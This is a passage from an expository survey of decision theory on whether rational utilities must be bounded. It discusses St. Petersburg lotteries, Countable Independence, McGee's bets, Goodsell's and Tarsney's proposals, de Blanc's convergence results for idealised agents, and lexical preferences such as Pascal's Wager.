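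1. Lin prefers her own ticket to every finite sum of money.
2. Every prize of the sweetened ticket is a finite sum. By the seventh postulate, she must find her own ticket at least as good as the sweetened one.
3. The sweetened ticket pays $2 more half of the time and never pays less. By Savage's earlier postulates, she must find it better than her own.

Lin cannot satisfy both requirements. The same conflict arises if we replace the dollar prizes with any outcomes whose utilities are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. If an agent's utilities have no lower limit, a lottery over worse and worse outcomes produces the same conflict.

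A defender of unbounded utilities could reply that the sweetened ticket is obviously better, so the example refutes the seventh postulate. This reply has some force, because the raffle differs from the St. Petersburg ticket. In the raffle, we assume that at least one of the flats is as good as the ticket. Someone who likes her own flat at least as much as that one must then like it at least as much as the ticket, which follows from transitivity without the postulate. This reasoning does not apply to a St. Petersburg ticket, which is better than every prize it could yield. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lottery can be better than all of its own prizes.

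### A lottery better than itself

The statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick discussed a stronger form of independence in 1954, which leads to a more direct contradiction. The ordinary axiom concerns mixtures of finitely many lotteries, while the stronger form, which Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence, also covers infinite mixtures whose parts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

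Countable Independence applies to two infinite lists of lotteries, X₁, X₂, X₃, … and Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, …, where each Yᵢ is at least as good as Xᵢ. It implies that, for any fixed probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, a gamble that gives each Yᵢ with probability pᵢ is at least as good as a gamble that gives each Xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The first gamble is strictly better if some Yᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than Xᵢ.

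Suppose Lin has played the St. Petersburg lottery and is about to collect her winnings. The cashier offers to exchange them, whatever they are, for a new ticket.

1. If she has won $2, she prefers the new ticket. The same is true if she has won $4, $8 or any other prize, because she prefers a ticket to every finite sum.
2. By Countable Independence, a ticket with a guaranteed exchange is therefore better than an ordinary ticket.
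3. But a ticket with a guaranteed exchange always ends in a new ticket, so it gives exactly the same chances of the same sums as an ordinary ticket.

We can describe the lottery as a mixture of its prizes or as a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the prize it replaces, so the lottery is better than itself.

With a bounded utility function, the first step fails. Suppose the prize for heads on toss n has utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the prizes are worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The lottery's expected utility is then 2/3. An agent with these utilities would exchange the $2 prize for a new ticket but would keep the $4 prize or any larger one.

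Countable Independence does not refer to continuity, so this argument also applies to people who reject the continuity axiom. It applies only to agents who have preferences about such lotteries, and some defenders of unbounded utilities restrict the permitted lotteries for this reason. Russell and Isaacs also find that some infinite values can be consistent with Countable Independence, so strictly speaking the argument rules out only utilities that are finite but unbounded.

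### Christiano's version without a utility function

The proof above still assumes that Lin averages dollars. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano derived a contradiction from much weaker assumptions. He showed that no preferences can satisfy three conditions at once, without assuming that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of lotteries, or even has transitive preferences.

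- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each more than twice as good as the last when measured from some starting outcome X₀. In terms of preferences, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁ for certain, an even chance of X₀ or X₃ is better than X₂ for certain, and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is also better than X₀.
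- Dominance: if we replace every part of a mixture, which may have infinitely many parts, with something better, the new mixture is better than the old one.

Let L be the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose we replace each prize Xₙ with an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than L.

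In the new lottery, half of each replacement is X₀, so the total chance of X₀ is 1/2. The chance of X₁ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of X₂ is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in L, so the new lottery is L. That makes L better than L, which Antisymmetry forbids.

If outcomes can get both better and worse without limit, even a weaker form of Dominance leads to a contradiction. This form implies only that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than the status quo is itself worse than the status quo, and likewise for better. Let the status quo have utility 0, and consider a lottery over outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If we pair the outcomes in order, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 and every later pair is also negative, so the lottery is worse than the status quo. But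 if we leave the first outcome by itself and pair the rest in order, the first outcome contributes 1/2, the first pair contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair is also positive, so the lottery is better than the status quo.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares a related argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + …, which goes to plus infinity if we bracket it one way and to minus infinity if we bracket it another way. We conclude that the series has no sum, not that there must be a largest integer. Similarly, an agent with unbounded utilities could say that the lottery over 1, −3, 9 and so on has no value she can compare with the status quo. She would then give up completeness, which many philosophers already doubt.

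That reply does not work against Christiano's first proof, which never adds up utilities. It regroups only probabilities, and since these are all positive and sum to 1, regrouping them cannot change the total. Giving up completeness would not help either, because the proof does not assume it. An agent who has the endless sequence of preferences and can rank lotteries like L has to reject Dominance for infinite mixtures. Christiano thought the easiest way out was to give up Unbounded Utilities, though he noted that people can't choose what to prefer. He later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

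### McGee's infinitely many bets

Other arguments try to show that unbounded utilities can lead an agent into a sure loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a series of bets that each look good to such an agent but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present the bets with the stakes below. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Bill, whose utility equals his wealth in dollars, can accept or refuse each bet.

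| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

In all other cases, no money changes hands. The list continues forever. Each loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and each win is twice the previous win plus $3.

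Every bet has a positive expected gain, so Bill accepts them all, but he ends up exactly $1 worse off however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10. If it comes on toss 4, he wins $45 on the fourth bet and loses $46 on the fifth. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on the first bet.

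McGee acknowledged that nobody could place infinitely many bets. But *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes him as saying he would be surprised if we could be rational only because we make finitely many choices.

Arntzenius and colleagues think this kind of argument fails in infinite cases. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece. If she follows this reasoning for all of them, she takes every piece and has to leave the Garden.

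Eve's preferences are sensible and don't require unbounded utilities, since she can never eat more than one apple. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that someone choosing a whole package at once should compare complete packages and not consider each piece separately. Eve should take a large but finite number of pieces. Bill should likewise accept a finite number of bets. The first n bets have a total expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, so he can get as close to $2 as he likes. There is no best number of bets, but he can avoid the sure loss.

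Suppose Eve has to decide about one piece at a time, can't commit herself in advance, and knows that taking one piece won't affect her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They blame the loss on her inability to bind herself, not on any irrational choice.

Arntzenius and colleagues also divide Ivan's bets among infinitely many people, so that each person risks only $1. For example, four people could share the second bet, each with a 1/2 chance of losing $1 and a 1/4 chance of winning $2.25. Everyone has a favourable bet with small stakes, yet the group is certain to lose $1 in total. They take this as evidence that unbounded utilities are not the real source of the puzzle. But the comparison is imperfect, because no single person in the group accepts all the bets or has preferences about the group's total.

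Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, diagnoses the problem more precisely, using a version of McGee's bets in which each bet has an expected gain of £1. The first n bets are worth £n, but the complete series is worth −£1, so the expected value of the whole series is not the limit of the expected values of its finite parts. This can happen only if the running totals are unbounded. If they always stay between, say, −£1,000 and £1,000, an infinite series of favourable bets can't add up to a sure loss.

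So it matters that the stakes grow without limit. But Lopez-Wild uses the result to argue for restricting the bets we consider, not for bounding utilities, because no real casino could pay unlimited sums. He agrees with McGee that a person with unbounded utilities who faces infinitely many bets may have no rational plan available, but he does not think an unavoidable loss shows irrationality. McGee's bets are therefore weak evidence that Bill's preferences are at fault.

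### Lin's trip to Long Beach

Russell and Isaacs's ticket swap leads to a loss after only two choices. Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, A. She sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who will pay her $100 to swap it for B, a ticket of the same kind that depends on the tosses of a different coin. The round trip costs $50, so the trade would leave her with B and an extra $50. She prefers this to keeping A, so she sets off.

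When she arrives, she learns that B's coin landed heads on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. The trade would now give her $116 for A, which she values above every finite sum, so she keeps A and has spent $50 for nothing.

She would have refused even if B had turned out to be worth $16 million, because she would prefer an unresolved ticket to any known sum. She was therefore bound from the start to refuse the trade once she had seen the result, and she would have been $50 better off staying at home, however the coins landed.

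Lin could avoid this loss by predicting her refusal and staying at home, but Russell and Isaacs have another version for people who plan ahead. The seller will now visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. At the meeting she will learn what her ticket, A, is worth, and can then pay $100 to swap it for B. Lin knows that she will want to swap, whatever A turns out to be worth. At present, though, she would rather have A and lose $50 than have B and lose $100. So she in effect pays $50 not to learn what A is worth, when she could have attended the meeting, kept A and paid nothing.

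Her preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The principle applies to any division of the possibilities into a finite or countably infinite number of cases, each with positive probability, where exactly one case must be true. If an agent finds option B at least as good as option A given each case, she must find B at least as good as A overall. If she also strictly prefers B given at least one case, she must strictly prefer it overall. With finitely many cases, this is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle.

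If we divide the possibilities by the result of A's coin, Lin prefers B in every case, because each result makes A worth a known sum. If we instead divide them by the result of B's coin, she prefers A in every case. The principle therefore requires her to prefer B to A and A to B.

Someone could accept the principle for finitely many cases and reject it for infinitely many. Russell and Isaacs think this is hard to justify, because the main reasons for the finite version apply equally to the infinite one. People who violate either version can end up with a plan that was certain to be worse than another they could have followed, or pay to avoid information. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary. For example, before we look out of the window, we have no finite list of everything we might see.

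Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar two-step case, in which each of two tickets has an infinite expected value. If either ticket is worth more than $1, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If the first ticket is worth $4, for example, the second is worth about $4.57 on average. You learn the first ticket's value and may pay one cent for a bet that pays you the difference if the second is worth more and costs you the difference if it is worth less. You then forget the first ticket's value, learn the second's, and may pay another cent for the reverse bet. Both bets look good when you make them, but they cancel out and leave you two cents poorer. Arntzenius and colleagues find no fault in either choice. As in Eve's case, they say a rational person suffers because she can't bind her future self.

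Russell and Isaacs answer that the lesson of Satan's apple does not help Lin. Eve has infinitely many plans, and for every good one there is a better one, so she can't be blamed for failing to choose the best. Lin has only three plans: stay at home, go and trade, or go and keep her ticket. She ends up following the third, which is certain to be worse than the first, and no other plan is certain to be better than the first.

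The appeal to binding applies to Lin, but it doesn't depend on infinity. If a person's choices at different times are like the moves of different players, each of whom can be rational while the result is bad for all, then no sequence of choices can show that her preferences are irrational. This would also undermine the same argument for Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle, which supports expected utility theory in finite cases. A defender of unbounded utilities who makes this appeal must therefore give up one of the main arguments for the theory used to assign Lin a utility function.

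Russell and Isaacs also have an argument that doesn't depend on a sequence of choices. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's beliefs and preferences has seen the result of B's coin, and can advise her but can't tell her the result. It seems that Lin should follow the advice of someone who shares her aims and knows more. Whatever the result was, this friend will advise her to keep A. But a second such friend, who has seen only the result of A's coin, will advise her to take B, whatever that result was. Lin can predict both recommendations before anyone looks at a coin, and she can't follow both. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that a person with such preferences can control which ticket she will want by choosing which coin to look at, and they accept this as a strange consequence of their view.

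## The case for unbounded utilities

Defenders of unbounded utilities accept that they conflict with several principles about infinite lotteries, but would rather give up the principles.

### Wanting more without limit

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this attitude when he remarked about McGee's bets that "the utility function is not up for grabs." In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he argues that someone whose decision rule makes her lose should replace the rule. Changing her preferences to make the rule look good would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 because her favourite rule earns only $1,000.

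Yudkowsky's own example is length of life. He would never prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years, however large N is, to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). He says this is enough to make his utility function unbounded.

His preference isn't enough to require unbounded utilities. Suppose n years of life have utility n/(n + 1), eternal life has utility 1.1, and immediate death has utility 0. The first option is then always worth less than 0.800001, and the second is worth more than 0.88, so a bounded function fits his preference. The preference mainly rules out very long lives coming arbitrarily close to eternal life in value. To have unbounded utilities, he would have to be willing to trade an ordinary lifespan for any chance of a longer finite life, however small the chance, provided that life was long enough. Someone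 could want life that much, and it is hard to say what would be irrational about it.

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) gives a more persuasive argument, which he credits to McGee and others. It concerns a choice between two gambles on the same fair coin.

- Chocolate: if the coin lands heads, only one person ever lives, happily and with an extra chocolate bar. If it lands tails, 100 million people are born, but 99 million of them die painlessly as babies and the rest live happily.
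- No Chocolate: if the coin lands heads, the one person lives happily without the extra bar. If it lands tails, all 100 million people live happily.

Suppose k happy lives have utility k/(k + 1) and the chocolate bar adds one millionth. The deaths of 99 million babies then reduce utility by about 0.99 millionths, so Chocolate is the better gamble. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. A different bounded function might give the right answer here, but it would fail in the same way for some larger population. An unbounded function avoids the problem even if utility rises more slowly than the number of lives, for example with its square root.

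This argument is about which gamble is morally better, so it doesn't show that everyone's preferences are unbounded. Someone who cares only about her own comfort may well have bounded utilities. But defenders of unbounded utilities only need to show that a rational person can have them.

### Restricting the lotteries

Many lotteries with no largest prize still have a finite expected utility. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize has utility n if this happens on toss n. The prize is certain to be worth at least 1, has a 1/2 chance of being worth at least 2, a 1/4 chance of being worth at least 3, and so on. Its expected utility is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which equals 2. The sum is finite because the probabilities shrink much faster than the prizes grow.

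This suggests keeping unbounded utilities and restricting the lotteries. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms for preferences over a set of permitted lotteries. The set must contain every mixture of finitely many permitted lotteries, but it can leave out mixtures of infinitely many. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when some utility function gives every permitted lottery a finite expected utility and those expected utilities rank the lotteries as she does. The set can include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, like the one above, without forcing her utilities to be bounded.

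Allowing only lotteries with finite expected utility avoids the contradictions used to argue for a bound. Lin's St. Petersburg ticket has no finite expected utility, so it is excluded. The lottery in Christiano's first proof, whose prizes more than double in value each time their probability halves, is excluded for the same reason.

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, repairs Savage's theory in a similar way. Savage required an agent to have preferences between all possible acts. Wakker attributes the bound on utilities to this completeness requirement, the only postulate he relaxes, while other writers mainly attributed it to Savage's sixth and seventh postulates.

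Wakker uses a condition called truncation-continuity to decide which acts to include. Suppose we reduce every prize above some ceiling to the ceiling itself. The condition requires that we can make the loss in expected utility as small as we like by setting the ceiling high enough. A similar condition applies to very bad outcomes. In the lottery above, a ceiling of 10 reduces expected utility by 1/512, and a ceiling of 20 reduces it by 1/524,288. For a St. Petersburg lottery, every ceiling removes an infinite amount. Wakker shows how to state the condition in terms of preferences, so we could in principle test it by observing choices.

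His theorem covers every distribution of utilities with a finite mean, including normal distributions, which have no highest or lowest value. This is useful in statistics. If measurement errors are normally distributed and a statistician's loss is proportional to the size of the error, her loss has no upper limit, but her expected loss is finite. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) had already relaxed Savage's completeness requirement for similar reasons, though Wakker thinks her version leaves many problems open.

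Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory restricts gambles in another way. In a comment on the online post *Utility need not be bounded*, its author explains that the agent in this theory has preferences about how the world might be and can't invent new gambles at will. Every prospect has a finite utility, but there need not be a highest or lowest utility.

### Lotteries the agent might believe in

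An agent can believe that she might face a lottery even if a theory excludes it. A commenter raises this objection to *Utility need not be bounded*, a post whose revision of Savage's axioms excludes some infinite games. He gives such games a small positive probability and has preferences about them. He compares the revision to claiming to get around Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, by excluding the elections that cause the difficulty.

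The post's author replies that Savage's axioms exclude even more, and that no theory can accommodate every preference. But a bounded agent can evaluate a St. Petersburg lottery with prizes in dollars. Savage's theory only prevents her from valuing the dollars without limit. An agent with unbounded utilities is in a worse position if she thinks there is even a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance that she is about to play a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility. If her choice between tea and coffee doesn't affect that chance, both have infinite expected utility, so she can't use expected utility to choose between them.

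Jeffrey thought we could dismiss the St. Petersburg lottery because nobody has enough money to pay every possible prize. Goodsell answers that a lottery can have infinite expected utility even if the agent isn't certain she would be paid. Suppose someone promises her a prize with utility 4ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n, and she thinks the chance that he would pay that prize is only 1/2ⁿ. Each possible stopping point still adds 4ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to her expected utility, so the total is infinite even though her trust in him falls towards zero as the prizes grow.

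In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that the problem is unavoidable for some very open-minded agents. He considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that fits its observations and that a computer program could express. These probabilities can shrink along the list of programs, but each must stay above a positive lower limit that a program could calculate. Theorists use such "universal" distributions to describe idealised AI systems. If the utilities can also be calculated by a program, the agent's expected utilities converge if and only if its utility function is bounded.

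The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers.

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces. No program can calculate a function that stays above B for ever, so B overtakes every calculable function infinitely often.
2. For each n, there is a hypothesis on which the agent's utility is at least B(n) in size, whether positive or negative. We can write this hypothesis as a program by adding a fixed set of instructions to the program that produced B(n).
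3. Because the lower limit on probabilities is calculable, B(n) is infinitely often larger than 1 divided by the probability of the corresponding hypothesis.
4. In each of these cases, probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares only about its own perceptions. Every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them. De Blanc suggests four changes: consider fewer hypotheses, use utilities that no program can calculate, let utility depend on something other than perceptions, or use a bounded utility function. He thinks bounding the function may be the simplest. Letting utility depend on more than perceptions is the most natural change for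 people, who care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. But then the proof no longer applies, and the expected utilities might still fail to converge.

The result shows that restricting lotteries can mean restricting beliefs, though it doesn't refute anyone's actual preferences, since nobody's beliefs follow a universal distribution. An agent could assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that involve more utility, but then its beliefs about the world would depend on what it wants. Goodsell has a similar worry about Jeffrey's position. If every happy life adds the same utility, that position requires the expected number of happy lives to be finite. Goodsell thinks decision theory gives us no more reason to believe this than to believe that the expected mass of gold in the universe is finite.

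Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence about the future plausibly supports a distribution with no expected value, even if every possible outcome has a finite value. If he is right, someone who cares about the total value of the future can never favour one real option over another by comparing expected values. Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory so that it can rank such prospects.

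### The price of admitting St. Petersburg lotteries

In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found a drawback to including St. Petersburg lotteries. Their example uses three tickets with prizes in units of utility.

Ticket Z is an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, which pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. We also toss a second fair coin once. If the second coin lands heads, ticket H pays twice as much as Z and ticket T pays 2. If it lands tails, H pays 2 and T pays twice as much as Z.

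| Toss on which the first coin lands heads | Total from two Z tickets | Payments from H and T, in either order | Total from H and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 and 2 | 34 |

Tickets Z, H and T each give a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on, so it seems that an agent should value them equally and not mind swapping two Z tickets for H and T. But the swap always gains her exactly 2.

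Seidenfeld and colleagues use Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which an agent's values are the prices at which she would trade. She must also accept any finite combination of such trades. On this theory, she has to value at least one of H and T more highly than Z, so her preferences depend on more than the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can't represent such a preference, because it treats H, T and Z as the same lottery.

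The problem disappears if every lottery has a finite expected utility and the agent values it at that amount. Suppose Z pays n instead of 2ⁿ, and the second coin determines which of H and T pays n + 1 and which pays 1. All three tickets again have the same probability of each payoff, and H and T together always pay 2 more than Z. If each ticket is worth v, then 2v = v + 2, so v = 2, which is the expected utility.

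De Finetti's theory also allows an agent to value such a ticket at more than 2, but she would then have to value some of these tickets differently. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (Cassese 2023) restricts the available acts less than most theories that allow unbounded utilities. Its formula allows a similar excess over expected utility, which Cassese calls a "bubble".

### Ranking lotteries without giving them a number

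Goodsell keeps the principle that lotteries with the same chances are equally good. On his view, Z, H and T are equally good, although H and T together are better than two Z tickets. Replacing each ticket in a package with an equally good one can therefore improve the package. He finds this easier to accept than giving different values to lotteries with the same chances.

Goodsell's theory, which he also published as *Decision theory unbound* (2024), keeps completeness, transitivity and the ordinary independence axiom. It still ranks lotteries with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. It replaces continuity for lotteries with the principle of stochastic dominance, which says that a lottery is better than any lottery it stochastically dominates. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something better than that outcome,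 and for some outcome it gives a higher chance.

Goodsell's axioms, which he proves are consistent, give sensible rankings where expected utility gives none. The sweetened St. Petersburg ticket dominates the ordinary one, so it is better, even though both have infinite expected utility. The ordinary ticket is better than every sure outcome.

The main principle Goodsell gives up is the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. If the first coin lands heads on toss n, Z pays 2ⁿ, while H has an even chance of paying 2ⁿ⁺¹ or 2, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. H is therefore better than Z given any value of n, but Goodsell counts the two tickets as equally good overall. An agent who follows his theory is indifferent between the tickets now, but she knows she would pay to swap Z for H once she learned n. This is much like Lin's situation, and Goodsell accepts it as a surprising consequence of unbounded utility.

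Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, acknowledges that a result by Luc Lauwers makes completeness, given the other axioms, unacceptable to mathematicians who insist on explicit constructions. We can know that a complete ranking exists without having a rule that tells us how it ranks every pair of lotteries.

The 2025 paper narrows this gap by adding two symmetry principles. The ranking of lotteries should stay the same if we shift or stretch all the utilities, and it should reverse if we also flip their signs. These principles give exact values to some lotteries that have no expected utility. For example, let P be the lottery that yields utilities −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its expected utility would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which does not converge.

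1. P has a 1/2 chance of paying −2. Otherwise, it gives the same chances as P with every prize multiplied by −2.
2. Suppose P is better than a sure −1/2. By symmetry, P with every prize multiplied by −2 is worse than a sure 1.
3. P is then worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This contradicts the supposition.
4. Supposing that P is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. By completeness, P is exactly as good as −1/2.

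The same reasoning gives a value of 1/5 to the lottery over 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on from Christiano's second proof. On Goodsell's axioms, it is therefore better than the status quo, even though we can pair its outcomes so that every pair is worse. With a further continuity assumption, Goodsell also gives a value of ln 2, about 0.69, to the Pasadena game, a lottery whose expected utility depends on the order in which we add its terms.

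### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general principle of choice in place of maximising expected utility. At first the principle looks much too weak. For example, a bet with an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 has an expected gain of 1, but it doesn't dominate refusing, because refusing carries no risk of a loss.

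Tarsney answers that the agent is usually uncertain about much more than the bet. If she cares about the total value in the world, most of what she cares about depends on things she doesn't know and can't affect. Suppose this background value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its probability density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 units away from zero. Then, for any given amount, taking the bet raises the chance that the total value exceeds it.

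| Total value to exceed | Chance if she refuses | Chance if she bets |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.6% |

With this background uncertainty, the bet dominates refusing, so she must take it. Tarsney shows that the same is true of many other gambles with a higher expected value, but not of those that depend on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. For example, suppose she can give up 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining a trillion. The expected gain is 999, but accepting reduces her chance of a total above 0 from 50% to about 45%. The gamble therefore doesn't dominate refusing, and she may turn it down.

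She may also choose a large enough sure prize over a St. Petersburg ticket, but she must still prefer the sweetened ticket to the ordinary one. In exchange, Tarsney gives up a complete ranking of options. When neither option stochastically dominates the other, she may choose either, so two people with the same beliefs and utilities can rationally make different choices. How much guidance she gets also depends on her background uncertainty. Tarsney thinks anyone who cares about the total value in the world must have such uncertainty, but a gambler who cares only about tonight's winnings may have very little.

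## The case for infinite values, and other preferences that no single number represents

Defenders of unbounded utilities give every outcome a finite value. Other philosophers think some goods are infinitely better than others, so that any chance of the greater good, however small, is better than a guarantee of the lesser one. This preference violates the continuity axiom, so they have to argue that rationality doesn't require continuity.

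Some moral views seem to involve preferences of this kind. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* mentions Kant's apparent view that we may never lie, even to protect others from harm, and the common view that we should never kill an innocent person to spare any number of people mild headaches. Like the refusal of torture, these views conflict with continuity only if they also cover risks, so that preventing headaches, however many, could not justify even the smallest chance of a death.

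Continuity is also harder to test than the other axioms. Someone who won't accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a candy bar may still satisfy it, because she might accept a smaller risk, whereas three choices are enough to reveal a violation of transitivity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, report the suspicion that economists assume continuity more because it is mathematically convenient than because it describes behaviour. Russell and Isaacs, who share this suspicion, work out what decision theory looks like without the axiom.

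### Maggie's day out

In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie will spend the day at the aquarium, at the park or at home, and she prefers them in that order. We can write each lottery as a pair (q, p), where q is the probability of the aquarium, p is the probability of the park, and the remaining probability is that she stays at home.

Maggie's preferences are lexical, meaning that she ranks lotteries the way a dictionary orders words. She prefers the lottery with the higher q, whatever the values of p, and looks at p only if the two values of q are equal. She therefore prefers (0.001, 0) to (0, 1), giving up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aquarium. She prefers (0.3, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.1) because the values of q are equal and 0.7 is the higher value of p.

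Maggie satisfies every axiom except continuity. She can compare any two pairs, and her ranking is transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference in each component of their pairs by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

No real-valued utility function represents Maggie's preferences. She would give up the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small, and no finite utility for the aquarium is high enough to produce that choice every time. The same is true of every infinite preference.

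We can't avoid this by giving real numbers directly to lotteries and dropping the requirement that they average.

1. For each q between 0 and 1, compare the lottery (q, 0) with the lottery (q, 1 − q). Maggie prefers the second, so its number must be higher. Between the two numbers there is always a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers.
2. For a larger q, both lotteries are better than both of the earlier ones. Their numbers are higher, so the fraction between them is a different one.
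3. We therefore need a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because we can put all the fractions in a numbered list but can't do so with the real numbers.

### Pascal's Wager

One possible solution is to give the aquarium infinite utility. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal did something like this in his argument for believing in God. In the reconstruction given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, believing has infinite utility if God exists, because it leads to salvation, and every other result has finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists. If p is above 0, the expected utility of believing is infinite, because it equals p × ∞ plus a finite amount. The expected utility of not believing is finite, so we should believe.

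The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek noticed a flaw in Pascal's reasoning. Suppose someone tosses a coin and decides to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so her expected utility is the same as if she believed outright. The same is true if she makes her belief depend on winning a lottery. Even someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has infinite expected utility too, and the theory no longer recommends belief over anything else.

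Writing "∞" therefore misrepresents the preference. Someone who thinks heaven is infinitely better than lunch would surely rather have heaven for certain than toss a coin for heaven or lunch. Independence also requires this, but both options have an expected utility of ∞. Smith describes a similar problem with infinitely bad outcomes. A doctor has three drugs that could cure a patient but have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing him. She should obviously choose the third, but if death has a utility of −∞, all three drugs have the same expected utility.

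The philosopher Bradley Monton defended Pascal by arguing that a person whose coin lands tails is back where she started, so if tossing was rational before, it is rational to toss again. If she keeps tossing, she is certain to believe eventually. But this depends on which chances she uses. Suppose she will believe if a four-sided die lands on 1, then if a nine-sided die does, then a sixteen-sided die, and so on through the squares. Her chance of never believing is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2. Even if she were always to end up believing, an infinite value would still give the doctor no reason to choose the safest drug.

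One repair is to add the rule that, among options with infinite expected utility, we should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite good. Roy Sorensen objected that this rule is ad hoc. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, tries to give it a better foundation by replacing utilities with relative utilities. The rule also follows directly if we represent preferences in the way Maggie's example suggests.

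### Ordered lists and nonstandard numbers

In 1952 Melvin Hausner proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that does not assume continuity. Fishburn later gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). Blume and colleagues state the result for finitely many outcomes, n. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if an ordered list of utility functions represents them. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected value on the first function, uses the second only if the first gives a tie, and so on. The list never needs more than n − 1 functions.

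Representing Maggie's preferences over the three outcomes takes two functions. The first gives the aquarium 1 and the other outcomes 0, and the second gives the park 1 and home 0. The second function can give the aquarium any number, because that function matters only when two lotteries have the same chance of the aquarium, and the number then adds the same amount to both expected values.

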